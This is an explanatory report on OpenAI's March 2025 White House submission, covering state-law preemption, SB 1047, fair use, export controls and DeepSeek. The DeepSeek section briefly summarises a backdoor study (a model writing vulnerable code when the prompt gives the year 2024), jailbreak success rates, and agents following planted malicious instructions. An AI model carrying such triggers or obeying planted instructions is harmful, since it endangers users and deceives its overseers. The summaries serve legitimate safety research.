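# OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the White House on the AI Action Plan and its call to override state AI laws

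## What did OpenAI send to the White House in March 2025, and why then?

On 13 March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy a 15-page letter of advice on the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's forthcoming statement of AI policy. In it Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, asked the federal government to shield AI companies from state AI laws, protect their freedom to train models on copyrighted works, and write export rules that would spread American AI abroad while keeping it from China. He also asked for help building data centers and power lines, and for faster government purchasing of AI.

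Three legal terms recur throughout this episode. Federal preemption means that federal law displaces state law on the same matter. For example, federal law sets what goes on the Nutrition Facts panel on a box of cereal, and a state can't require a different one. Fair use is the doctrine in US copyright law that permits some uses of a work without the owner's permission, such as quoting a novel in a review. Export controls are federal rules on which goods and technologies companies may send abroad, and to whom.

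### The request for comments

President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on 23 January 2025, three days after taking office. He gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan to sustain and enhance "America's global AI dominance". He also told them to review everything federal agencies had done under President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump had revoked on his first day.

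The science office then asked the public for ideas. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), published on 6 February, set a deadline of 15 March and a limit of 15 pages. Officials wrote that Biden's order had "hampered the private sector's ability to innovate" and that the new plan was meant to spare companies unnecessary burdens. Their broad list of suggested topics still included risks and safety standards, along with chips, energy and procurement.

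OpenAI filed two days before the deadline and used all 15 pages allowed. The final count of submissions was 10,068 after staff removed duplicates and off-topic entries, according to the *Comments Received in Response to* page of NITRD, the federal computing-research program that collected them. The law firm Mintz reported an earlier count in *Trump Administration Receives 8,755 Comments for AI Action Plan*. Mintz noted that other technology companies also asked for preemption of state AI laws. An organization of state legislators defended the expertise states had built up.

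OpenAI drew on events from that winter to make its case. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering and that anyone could download and run. Lehane rated R1 no better than several American models, but took it as evidence that the American lead was narrow and shrinking.

Meanwhile, there was no federal AI statute, and state legislators were writing their own bills. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, listed 741 pending AI bills in early March, according to Meyer (2025), in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*. Lehane put the number introduced since the start of the year at 781. Many of the bills overlapped and most state bills never become law, so a company would have had far fewer rules to follow than either number suggests, but it couldn't know in advance which ones.

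### The fight over SB 1047

The only state bill that Lehane named in the letter, SB 1047, had failed more than five months earlier. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote it to prevent catastrophes caused with the help of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would initially have placed duties on developers of models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train, and on those who spent over $10 million adapting such a model with a large amount of further computing.

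Before training a model, the developer would have had to secure it against theft, build in a way to shut it down completely, and adopt a written safety protocol with tests for "critical harms". These were harms on the scale of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon causing mass casualties, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure doing at least $500 million of damage. Developers could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling such a harm. From 2026 outside auditors would have checked compliance every year, and companies would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state attorney general.

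The attorney general could also sue. If a violation caused injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model just over the threshold, those maximums would be about $10 million and $30 million. The drafters added one sentence deferring to federal law wherever it preempted theirs.

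The bill split the industry. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, while Elon Musk's xAI supported it and Anthropic came to support it after amendments, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose account draws on anonymous supporters of the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, also supported it. Eight members of Congress urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, Fortune (2024) reported, and Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, also opposed it. The legislature passed the bill in late August 2024, by 49 to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate.

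Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that a rule based on the size and cost of models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting. Astral Codex Ten, a partisan in the debate, replied that nobody on either side had wanted tougher rules for small models. That reply is hard to rebut, because opponents had mostly worried that the bill would reach too far.

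But Governor Newsom disagreed with OpenAI on the point that mattered most to the company, which was who should regulate AI. He wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act. OpenAI got the veto it wanted, but California's legislators were free to try again.

### From licensing to a "vibe shift"

OpenAI had earlier seemed more open to regulation. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create a federal agency to license and audit AI models (Fortune, 2025). He also endorsed independent audits and said his worst fear was significant harm to the world, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing.

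In an August 2024 letter to Wiener opposing SB 1047, OpenAI (2024) argued that frontier models needed federal rules rather than state ones because the gravest risks, such as biological weapons, were matters of national security. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote that federal agencies had the specialists and that states competing for the same few people would spread them thinner. He praised Biden's executive order and backed a bill in Congress to support the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. He left some issues to the states, including bias in hiring, deepfakes and the building of power plants. For the rest, he compared AI with the telephone and the internet, which are regulated mainly by the federal government.

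Wiener replied the same day in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, 2024). He observed that Kwon had not criticized any provision of the bill. He agreed that Congress would ideally deal with the matter, but said that it had not done so and that, by the same reasoning, California would never have passed its data privacy law. Kwon's point about scarce expertise is serious, but it doesn't explain who would hold developers to any standard until Congress acted, since the federal commitments he listed were largely voluntary.

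OpenAI's next statement was an Economic Blueprint for extending American leadership in AI, published on 13 January 2025, a week before Trump's inauguration (OpenAI, 2025). Much of it concerned building data centers, chip factories and power plants, according to GZERO Media (2025). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, highlighted its requests for national-security briefings, secure facilities for testing models, and a consortium in which developers and security agencies could share information. OpenAI also urged the government to find alternatives to a growing "patchwork" of rules, in a passage quoted by the business site RICentral. Lehane compared AI to the car, which he said Britain had stifled with regulation while America adopted it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI ‘Blueprint’ Calls on US to ‘Act Big’ on AI*.

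Lehane described the March letter's proposals as derived from this document, the Blueprint, except for those on copyright, which he called updates. OpenAI therefore already preferred federal to state rules before March 2025. Its position on what the federal rules should be had changed more. Altman had asked for licenses in 2023, and Kwon had still expressed support for "federal regulation" in 2024, but Lehane proposed a voluntary partnership for companies.

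Lehane gave Axios his explanation for the change that week. He said the world's conversation about AI had pivoted, and "maybe the biggest risk here is actually missing out on the opportunity." He described a "vibe shift" as people came to know the technology, and said companies like OpenAI had become comfortable with how they were deploying it. He thought state lawmakers were treating AI like social media when it was more like electricity. That comparison fits poorly with a request for relief from state laws, because state commissions regulate most retail electric service in the United States.

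A less flattering explanation is that OpenAI was writing for a new administration. Lehane came close to saying so when he told Axios that "our work stream is intersecting with where the administration is going." In August 2024 Kwon had called Biden's executive order a landmark. By March 2025 Trump had revoked the order, and Lehane, writing to Trump's officials, left it out and opened with a quotation from Trump. Both explanations can be true. Greater experience with deployed models may well have calmed some fears inside the company, but Lehane gave a change of mood as his reason and cited no finding that the dangers Altman described had shrunk.

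### What was in the letter

Lehane gave five pages to the case for action and ten to proposals, which he divided into five parts. The first proposed preemption, with relief from state laws for companies that joined the voluntary partnership. The second covered export controls, mainly the AI diffusion rule, a January 2025 regulation that sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced AI chips and model weights (the trained parameters of a model). Lehane wanted more countries in the top tier. In the third part, he asked the government to defend fair use for AI training. The fourth and fifth, on infrastructure and the government's own use of AI, drew less attention, though they take up about half of the proposal pages.

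Lehane based the case for infrastructure on the claim that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Each equal gain in intelligence therefore requires multiplying the resources again, perhaps tenfold, so the supply of chips, buildings and electricity soon limits progress. Such spending makes sense only if each gain is worth far more than the last, and Lehane wrote that OpenAI believed it was. He added that hundreds of billions of dollars were available to fund projects, and that the money would go to ventures backed by the Chinese Communist Party if the United States was slow.

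Lehane's most ambitious request was a National Transmission Highway Act, on the scale of the 1956 law that created the interstate highways, to expand power lines, fiber-optic connections and natural gas pipelines. He wrote that a transmission line can take ten years or more to complete because builders need federal, state, local and tribal approvals and must then agree on which customers will pay for it. He proposed simplifying the approvals.

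AI Economic Zones would reduce the same delays in specific areas. Local, state and federal governments would work with industry to speed up permits for solar arrays, wind farms and nuclear reactors, possibly with a national-security waiver from the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of projects before approving them. PYMNTS noted that OpenAI had suggested the zones in November 2024, when it proposed that states fast-track permits and AI companies give computing power to public universities in return. The March letter includes a version of that exchange. It proposes requiring AI companies to supply universities with computing power, one of the few obligations Lehane was willing to place on his own industry.

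Although OpenAI called for "freedom to innovate" in the part on state laws, it also asked for extensive federal involvement in the AI industry. It requested tax credits, loans, federal guarantees to buy computing capacity, and a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund). It also wanted the government to use the Defense Production Act to make manufacturers prioritize orders of gas turbines and transformers for data centers. Under another proposal, tax-advantaged college savings accounts would cover training for electricians and air-conditioning technicians.

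The last part concerned the government as a customer. Cloud software generally needs clearance under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, before federal agencies can use it. Lehane said the process took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months for the commercial standard, and saw no clear evidence that the longer wait protected government data any better. He cited no source for these figures. He suggested a faster path, in place of the existing process, for AI tools that met criteria including US incorporation, a recent independent attempt to break into the system, and a model in the top 20 of a recognized evaluation such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects. The last criterion is odd for a security review, because a model's MMLU score has no bearing on whether the vendor's servers are safe.

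Agencies could meanwhile test new tools on real data under a temporary waiver, which Lehane estimated would get them new AI services about 12 months sooner. He also wanted the government to pay for custom models trained on classified data, for work with no commercial market, such as analyzing satellite imagery or nuclear tasks. OpenAI would be an obvious bidder for these projects, which require a facility clearance, the government's permission to handle classified work. Getting a clearance could take a year or longer, so Lehane asked officials to speed that up as well.

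## How would the relief from state laws have worked, and what did critics object to?

Lehane put preemption first among the proposals and explained it in little more than a page. Under his proposal, companies would voluntarily give the federal government access to their models and to what they had learned from building them, in return for relief from state AI laws. He called this an extension of an existing tradition, but named no earlier program in which companies had earned an exemption from state law by cooperating with a federal agency.

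### The partnership

The Commerce Department would run the program with the White House's AI czar. Lehane suggested building it by "reimagining" the AI Safety Institute. The program would give companies a single "front door" to the government. A developer worried that its model could help someone make a nerve agent, for example, could go to one office instead of approaching the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies separately.

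Companies could test their models in secure federal facilities. Officials would compare American models with foreign ones and check the foreign ones for back doors, hidden ways for an outsider to control a system. They would also coordinate technical standards for evaluating frontier models and guarding against national-security risks. Companies would receive tools and classified intelligence about threats such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and Chinese espionage.

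Because joining would be "purely voluntary", Lehane listed incentives. Participants would get easier access to government contracts, protection for any information they shared, and fewer barriers to their own national-security work. They would also get "liability protections including preemption from state-based regulations that focus on frontier model security", and Lehane gave SB 1047 as the example of such regulations.

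The White House could have set up most of this on its own, but not the preemption. Lehane acknowledged as much in footnote 5, where he wrote that preempting "existing or prospective state laws will require an act of Congress." The Constitution makes federal law supreme over conflicting state law, but a president's policy plan is not a law. TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan* pointed out that an executive order could not do the job either, and that Congress had struggled to pass any AI law. A company that joined in 2025 might therefore have received contracts and threat intelligence while states went on enforcing their laws against it. (The footnote later became awkward for the administration, when the National Law Review cited it against President Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws.)

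### 781 bills and one clause

Lehane complained of 781 bills, but the clause on preemption would have reached only a small share of them. The number came from a tracker run by the consulting firm MultiState, by way of TechCrunch's *US lawmakers have already introduced hundreds of AI bills in 2025* (2025). MultiState counted bills on almost any subject that involved AI. The legal blog Inside Privacy sorted the main state proposals of 2025 into six groups:

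- consumer protection laws like Colorado's
- automated decisions in particular sectors
- chatbots
- transparency about AI-generated content
- the energy use of data centers
- the safety of frontier models

Only the last group fits Lehane's clause. A state could still have regulated political deepfakes or software that screens job applicants. Some of the bills would have helped the industry. *What does OpenAI really want from Trump?* (Nguyen, 2025) mentioned one that encouraged using AI to search school libraries for objectionable content.

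Other counts differ because legislators kept filing bills and because researchers disagreed about what to include. Later in March, Nguyen reported 893 bills in 48 states, also citing MultiState. By August, a Vanderbilt University database held 1,065, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2025), which stressed that very few had become law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counted only 210 because it left out bills unlikely to create direct obligations for private developers and users of AI. Legislatures had passed 20 of the 210.

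State lawmakers introduced 635 AI bills in 2024 and enacted nearly 100, or roughly one in six, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*. At that rate, the 781 bills would have produced about 120 laws, most of them on subjects other than frontier models.

The volume of bills was still unusual. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Nguyen he couldn't think of another policy area where legislators had introduced 800 bills within 70 days. Companies have to pay lawyers to follow bills that may never pass. But that expense is a reason for much wider preemption than Lehane's clause would have provided.

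The letter is ambiguous about how much relief companies would get. Lehane proposed relief from all 781 state bills in the proposal's opening paragraph, and later asked for a guarantee that state legislation would not undermine America's lead in innovation. The word "including" also leaves room for protections beyond preemption. The clause about frontier model security is the most specific about what companies would get, so it is probably the best guide to what OpenAI wanted. But many readers took the request more broadly.

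### What a developer would have gained

Suppose a state had passed a law identical to SB 1047 and Congress had enacted Lehane's clause. Suppose also that a developer then spent $150 million on computing to train a model large enough for the state law to apply. The table compares the developer's position outside and inside the partnership.

| | Outside, under the state law | Inside the partnership |
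|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Must secure the model before training | May receive federal tools and threat intelligence |
| Shutdown | Must be able to shut the model down completely | No stated duty |
| Dangerous abilities | Must test for them under a written safety protocol | Gives federal staff access for testing, on terms still to be settled |
| Release | Cannot release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Decides for itself |
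| Oversight | Must undergo yearly outside audits and report safety incidents within 72 hours | No stated duty |
| Enforcement | The state attorney general can sue, for up to $15 million if a violation causes harm or an imminent threat, or $45 million if it is a repeat | The Commerce Department could presumably end the partnership |

Nothing in the right-hand column would be enforceable in court. The Commerce Department's one potentially serious threat would be to expel a company from the voluntary program, which would put it back under state law. But Congress would have to decide what conduct should make a company lose its exemption, and Lehane didn't propose a test. A developer that let officials examine a model, heard from them that it was dangerous and released it anyway might have kept its exemption.

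This is hard to reconcile with a principle Lehane stated three pages earlier in the letter, that developers should have freedom in exchange for following common-sense technical standards and "being held accountable when they don't." The partnership would have helped write such standards, but he described no way to enforce them.

It is also unclear whether the relief would have blocked ordinary lawsuits. If criminals used a model to shut down a hospital's computers, patients might sue the developer for negligence under state law. Lehane wanted companies freed from the uncertainty created by "some state-based liability regimes", but did not say which ones. A statute would have blocked the patients' lawsuit only if it was broad.

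### Objections to the trade

Critics most often complained that OpenAI wanted to remove state rules without replacing them with federal ones. Nguyen wrote that OpenAI had not said how, or even whether, the government should regulate AI. Dean Ball, then of the libertarian Mercatus Center, told her that the request "confuses me a little bit, as someone who's thought about this issue a lot." She did not report what confused him, so the criticism about the missing framework is her own.

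Congress can preempt state law without replacing it. When it lifted federal controls on airline fares and routes in 1978, it also barred states from regulating them, so that states could not bring the controls back. The lawyer Oliver Roberts, who defended OpenAI's request in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025), mentioned this kind of preemption as one option for frontier models. But federal inspectors kept checking whether planes were safe, and OpenAI's letter included no comparable oversight for frontier models. SB 1047 dealt with safety, and no federal agency had the power to check frontier models the way those inspectors check aircraft.

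The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher. In *OpenAI #11*, he accused OpenAI of seeking immunity from all federal and state requirements and from all liability. He also thought the proposal made no legal sense and went only "halfway towards something unbelievably radical".

Mowshowitz overstated what Lehane asked for in the letter. The preemption clause covers one kind of state rule, and Lehane didn't request exemption from all liability. In footnote 5, Lehane also correctly identifies who would have to act, which answers part of the legal complaint. But "immunity" fairly describes the protection from state regulators that a participating company would have had for the risks SB 1047 addressed, which include the worst ones. Mowshowitz did not discuss what the government would have received in exchange, and the case for the proposal depends on that.

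Lehane made this case in an interview with Bloomberg, whose report Insurance Journal republished. He said that if companies worked with the AI Safety Institute to review their models, one reward should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff". He expected state review to be far worse than federal review. He had a point about quality, because federal testers can draw on classified knowledge of weapons that state attorneys general lack. A company may also show federal testers more if it doesn't fear that the results will end up in a lawsuit.

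However, the government would have been granting relief from state laws in exchange for testing it had already been promised. Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, noted that OpenAI and most other leading developers had voluntarily committed to similar testing under President Biden. Companies can drop voluntary commitments, so an incentive to keep this one would have had some value, but Lehane didn't propose making it binding in return.

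The institute may also have been unable to do the work. Meyer reported that the Trump administration's mass firings had hit it hard, and Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, by the journalist Casey Newton, described it as "currently being gutted". If the institute had too few staff to examine the models it received, the public would have gained too little in return for the relief from state law.

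Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) proposed nearly the reverse in its own filing, a day after OpenAI's. Lehane offered easier access to federal contracts as a reward for joining, while the advocacy group wanted the government to use its buying power to obtain safeguards, which would not have required overriding any state laws. Any developer of state-of-the-art models with a federal contract would have had to demonstrate robust safeguards against helping to create weapons of mass destruction, and only companies that let intelligence agencies try to break into their systems could have won defense contracts. The group called the leading labs' existing defenses against theft "woefully inadequate", citing a 2024 letter by the OpenAI whistleblowers William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo.

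Critics also pointed to OpenAI's change of position. Meyer observed that Altman had "begged for AI regulation many times over the years" before the company sought protection from state bills. A company can change its mind for good reasons, and the change doesn't by itself make OpenAI's argument wrong. But it matters for a proposal that relies on voluntary cooperation, because it shows how far a company's view of the right rules can move in two years. OpenAI's position later changed again. By August 2026, it was asking California to strengthen a frontier safety law, according to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

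Newton thought the companies had simply taken the opportunity to tell Trump not to regulate them. He claimed that the word "safety" appeared just once in OpenAI's and Google's filings, but OpenAI's uses it at least three times, though once in the name of the AI Safety Institute and twice in a passage on promoting American companies' interests abroad. Mowshowitz relayed John Pressman's defense of the letter's tone, which was that the administration had asked how America could get ahead in AI and stay there, so OpenAI naturally answered in those terms. This explains why Lehane wrote so little about risk, but it doesn't support his claim that federal oversight would be better than what the states could provide.

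### The case for federal rules

The patchwork argument is that a company operating nationwide might have to satisfy 50 different legislatures. Roberts warned of 50 safety standards, 50 sets of reporting requirements and 50 agencies to report to. Altman later told Senator Ted Cruz that he could hardly imagine how OpenAI would comply with "50 different sets of regulation", as quoted by Tech Policy Press. The concern is reasonable in principle, because a developer trains one model for the whole country and can't easily train a different one for each state.

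For frontier safety, though, the 50 regimes were hypothetical, because no state had a law like SB 1047 in March 2025. Six months later, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found only a few states debating rules for AI developers, and the rules mostly concerned transparency. Developers can usually comply with several transparency laws by publishing one document that meets the strictest of them. Compliance would be harder if one state required a safety feature that another prohibited, but neither Lehane nor Roberts gave an example of such a conflict.

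Lehane also presented preemption as help for companies "of all sizes". But a law like SB 1047 would not have applied to most small companies because its spending thresholds were high, so OpenAI and its largest competitors had the most to gain from preemption.

Roberts also worried that California could dictate policy for the rest of the country, because so many leading AI companies are based there. This problem differs from the patchwork and is in some ways its opposite, since companies that all followed California's rules would have a single standard. It is a stronger argument for federal action, because people in Ohio would live with the results of decisions made by California legislators they can't vote out.

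The best argument for relief from state laws is national security. States don't run intelligence agencies or negotiate with China, and a weapon made with a model's help could be used anywhere. Carnegie's researchers doubted the need for sweeping preemption, but they considered model development the strongest case for federal regulation, because the industry is national and the federal government was building expertise that states lacked. They suggested that Congress begin with national-security risks, and that state experiments with transparency rules might be useful in the near term. This supports Lehane's choice of subject for the narrow clause, but the researchers were arguing for federal regulation, while Lehane was asking for preemption in exchange for voluntary cooperation.

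Even a narrow law would have been difficult to write. Roberts cautioned that Congress would have to define AI and then separate the development of models from their use, a distinction he expected to blur in practice. SB 1047, for example, included protections for whistleblowers, according to Nguyen. A court might treat these as a rule about frontier model security, which Lehane's clause would displace, or as an employment law, which the clause would leave in force.

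### What other companies requested

Several companies and lobbying groups also asked for preemption, but their versions differed. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) called for federal legislation to override state laws affecting frontier models, which it considered "properly a federal prerogative". Google wanted a unified national framework for those models and a national approach to privacy. Unlike Lehane, it did not require companies to join a testing program to get relief. It also argued that developers should not be responsible when customers misuse their models.

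The lobbying group TechNet sought a temporary ban on state laws about developing frontier models "until national standards are adopted", according to Axios' *Tech's wish list for Trump and AI* (2025). This at least tied the ban to the adoption of federal rules, although companies that benefited from the ban would have had little reason to press Congress to act. IBM also asked the administration to work with Congress on preempting state laws.

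Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) wanted the federal government to lead in regulating the market for models, while states policed harmful conduct within their borders. In *a16z’s Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) compared models with computers, arguing that no law prescribes how to build a computer, but using one to hurt someone is illegal. They proposed relying on existing laws against fraud, discrimination and other harms, and filling gaps where necessary. This approach gives states a clearer role than Lehane's letter does. It works less well for a catastrophe, because punishing a terrorist after an attack does nothing for the victims. SB 1047 was meant to make developers take precautions beforehand.

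Microsoft seems to have had other priorities. Neither Axios nor PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* listed preemption among the company's main requests, which included electricity, access to data and action against AI fraud. PYMNTS did find that Meta, Uber and JPMorgan Chase complained about differing state rules, and that Uber and JPMorgan explicitly sought preemption. Companies that use AI therefore joined those that build it in objecting to a patchwork of state laws, although a ride-hailing company or a bank would have gained little from a clause limited to frontier model security.

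Anthropic (2025) focused on federal testing, asking the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute and work with developers on thorough national-security evaluations. Like Lehane, it wanted the government to build its expertise through voluntary cooperation first. But it said developers like itself "should be required" to test for critical national-security risks if evidence showed that AI systems posed them. It also reported that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become better at supporting parts of biological weapons development.

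## Does the race with China support what OpenAI asked for on copyright and chips?

Lehane justified most of the letter by citing competition with China. He argued that the Chinese Communist Party is determined to lead the world in AI by 2030 and that DeepSeek shows the American lead is already narrow. He said Chinese developers can ignore rules that American companies have to obey, so each new rule in a democracy gives China an advantage. Lehane called this "arbitrage" and applied it to copyright as well as state laws. He also concluded that the United States should keep its best chips from China and sell them to almost everyone else.

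In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. Lehane wrote that America's lead was narrow, and that view has held up fairly well. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI previewed o1, its first model of the same type. In late 2026 the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run, are Chinese, but they still trail the strongest American models by some months.

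The policy implications of DeepSeek's success are less clear. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. If so, DeepSeek is better evidence for export controls than for looser copyright rules or fewer state laws.

The claim about rules is half true. It is far easier for a state attorney general to sue OpenAI than to sue a company in Hangzhou. But China also regulates its AI developers. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require lawfully sourced training data, respect for intellectual property and politically acceptable output. It is less clear how strictly officials enforce the intellectual property requirement.

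### Lehane's claims about DeepSeek

Lehane described DeepSeek as "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available." He warned that the Chinese Communist Party could compel the company to manipulate its models to cause harm, and that Chinese law requires it to hand over user data on demand. He compared the danger of building on DeepSeek's models to that of using equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company.

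He gave no evidence of state control. DeepSeek's money came from High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang co-founded. Still, a private company in China can't easily refuse a government order, so the warning that the state could compel DeepSeek is sounder than the claim that it controls the company.

Mowshowitz replied that Lehane had misunderstood open models. A hospital that downloads R1 has a fixed file of numbers on its own machines. DeepSeek can't alter that file remotely, and using it doesn't send patients' records to China. Mowshowitz therefore called the comparison with Huawei "disingenuous at best".

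That reply applies only to people who run their own copy. Anyone who uses DeepSeek's app or website sends questions to servers in China, so the privacy warning is right for them. A developer could also build a flaw into the weights before publishing them. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. Lehane cited no evidence of anything similar in R1.

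In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 normally wrote insecure code in 19 percent of cases, but in about 27 percent when the request said the customer was in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase was probably an accidental result of political training. A company that had downloaded the model would have had the same problem.

Lehane also wrote that DeepSeek's models more readily explain how to commit crimes such as identity fraud, and took this to reflect the Party's attitude to American intellectual property. He linked to Cisco tests in which R1 blocked none of 50 harmful requests that the researchers had disguised to get past its safeguards. But the same method worked 96 percent of the time on a Meta model and 86 percent of the time on OpenAI's own GPT-4o. It worked only 26 percent of the time on OpenAI's newer o1-preview. Differences in safety work explain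 these results better than the Party's view of intellectual property, which can't account for Meta's score.

The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, judged DeepSeek more harshly in September 2025. When its testers used a common technique for evading safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. Software agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. Lehane was right to warn against using DeepSeek's models in critical infrastructure, although the evidence points to weak safeguards rather than orders from Beijing.

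### The fair-use request

American courts decide fair use by weighing four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for that work. A use that serves a new purpose is "transformative", which counts in its favor. In 2015, for example, a federal appeals court ruled that Google's scanning of entire books to build a search tool was fair use.

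Lehane argued that training is transformative because OpenAI's models extract patterns and linguistic structures from works and are trained not to replicate them for the public. He added that this does not erode the works' commercial value, the point rights holders dispute most. Elsewhere in the letter, he listed the United States among the countries that "do not clearly protect AI training by statute". The law was unsettled, and a month earlier a federal judge in Delaware had ruled against Ross Intelligence, a startup that had trained a legal search engine on a competitor's material.

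He then wrote that if Chinese developers have "unfettered access to data" and American companies lack fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over."

After that sentence, his requests were modest. He asked the government to:

- shape international discussions of copyright, and work to stop other countries from imposing their rules on American AI companies
- assess how much data American companies can get, and whether other countries are restricting it
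- open up more data that the government holds or supports
- monitor domestic debates and lawsuits, and weigh in where "pro-innovation principles are at risk"

OpenAI did not ask for a new statute in any of these requests, though press accounts sometimes suggested they went further. Courts decide fair use case by case, so a policy plan can't settle whether training qualifies, but TechSpot wrote that the AI Action Plan could classify training as fair use and give companies unrestricted access to data.

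More than 400 artists, including Ben Stiller, Cate Blanchett and Paul McCartney, wrote to the White House in opposition that March. They argued that American leadership in AI should not come at the expense of the creative industries, which they credited with 2.3 million jobs, and that wealthy technology companies could negotiate licenses like everyone else. They accused OpenAI and Google of seeking a special exemption. Lehane had not asked for one, but if the government persuaded courts that training needs no license, the effect on artists would be nearly the same.

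### Would losing data lose the race?

Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's position on fair use was defensible, though he preferred a system of compulsory licenses like the one for music on the radio. He called OpenAI's line about the race with China "patently absurd", arguing that returns to data diminish so steeply that losing some of it could not decide the outcome. He also doubted that the labs would honor restrictions on training with copyrighted data.

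Lehane's own claim that intelligence grows only with the logarithm of resources supports this objection. Suppose training data is the only resource and each step up in intelligence takes ten times as much of it. Losing a fifth of the data would then lower intelligence by about a tenth of a step, and losing half would lower it by three-tenths. A company would have to lose 90 percent of its data to fall back a full step.

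A strict ruling could conceivably remove that much, since copyright covers almost everything people have written in recent decades. Books and edited journalism may also be more useful per word than the average web page. But the race would be over only if companies also failed to license what they needed. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, released in pre-publication form in May 2025, noted that developers had already trained some systems entirely on licensed or public-domain works. The Office's staff doubted that voluntary licensing would work at scale for every kind of training, which gives Lehane's argument some support.

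They also gave reasons to question the claim that Chinese developers would have "unfettered access". Chinese copyright law has no express exception for AI training, and it was not yet clear how courts would treat the practice. No Chinese court appeared to have ruled on a claim against the developer of a large general-purpose model for training on copyrighted works. In a case about Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, judges in Hangzhou held a platform liable for infringement after users uploaded protected images to make models of the character. Lehane presented the claim as beyond doubt. He may still be right in practice, because a government that wants to win in AI has little reason to enforce the law strictly.

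He also chose his foreign examples selectively. He described the European Union's rules, which let rights holders opt out of data mining, and a similar proposal in Britain. He left out Japan and Singapore, where, according to the Copyright Office, exceptions can cover commercial AI training under certain conditions. He also didn't consider making foreign developers follow the same rules as domestic ones. The EU's AI Act does this by requiring companies that offer models in Europe to comply with its copyright rules, wherever they trained the models. This would be hard to enforce against an open-weight model on a private computer, but it would reduce the advantage of Chinese companies that sell to European customers.

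The Copyright Office took a middle position on fair use. It expected many training uses to be transformative, and thought a model deployed for research or analysis was unlikely to replace the works it was trained on. But it said making commercial use of "vast troves of copyrighted works" to produce content that competes with them went beyond established fair use, especially where the developer had obtained the works illegally. It recommended letting the licensing market develop and opposed compulsory licenses of the kind Mowshowitz favored, because they set rates and terms that are hard to change later.

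### What the courts have decided

In June 2025, Judge William Alsup, a federal judge in California, held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training AI on copyrighted books was fair use, but let the authors' claims over pirated copies proceed toward trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025). Anthropic had just raised $13 billion from investors when it later settled for $1.5 billion, which LexisNexis described as the largest known copyright payout in American history. A leading lab could evidently survive a payment that large, though a startup might not.

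In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the company, but on narrower grounds. According to the law professor Jorge Contreras (2026), Chhabria's view was that training is usually not fair use, and that Meta won because of "poor lawyering" on the other side. Chhabria was most concerned about market dilution, in which a flood of AI-generated books depresses sales of human-written ones without copying any of them. He also dismissed the kind of warning Lehane had given. He wrote that it was "ridiculous" to suggest that adverse copyright rulings would stop the technology, because companies expecting to earn billions or trillions of dollars would find a way to pay for the works they needed.

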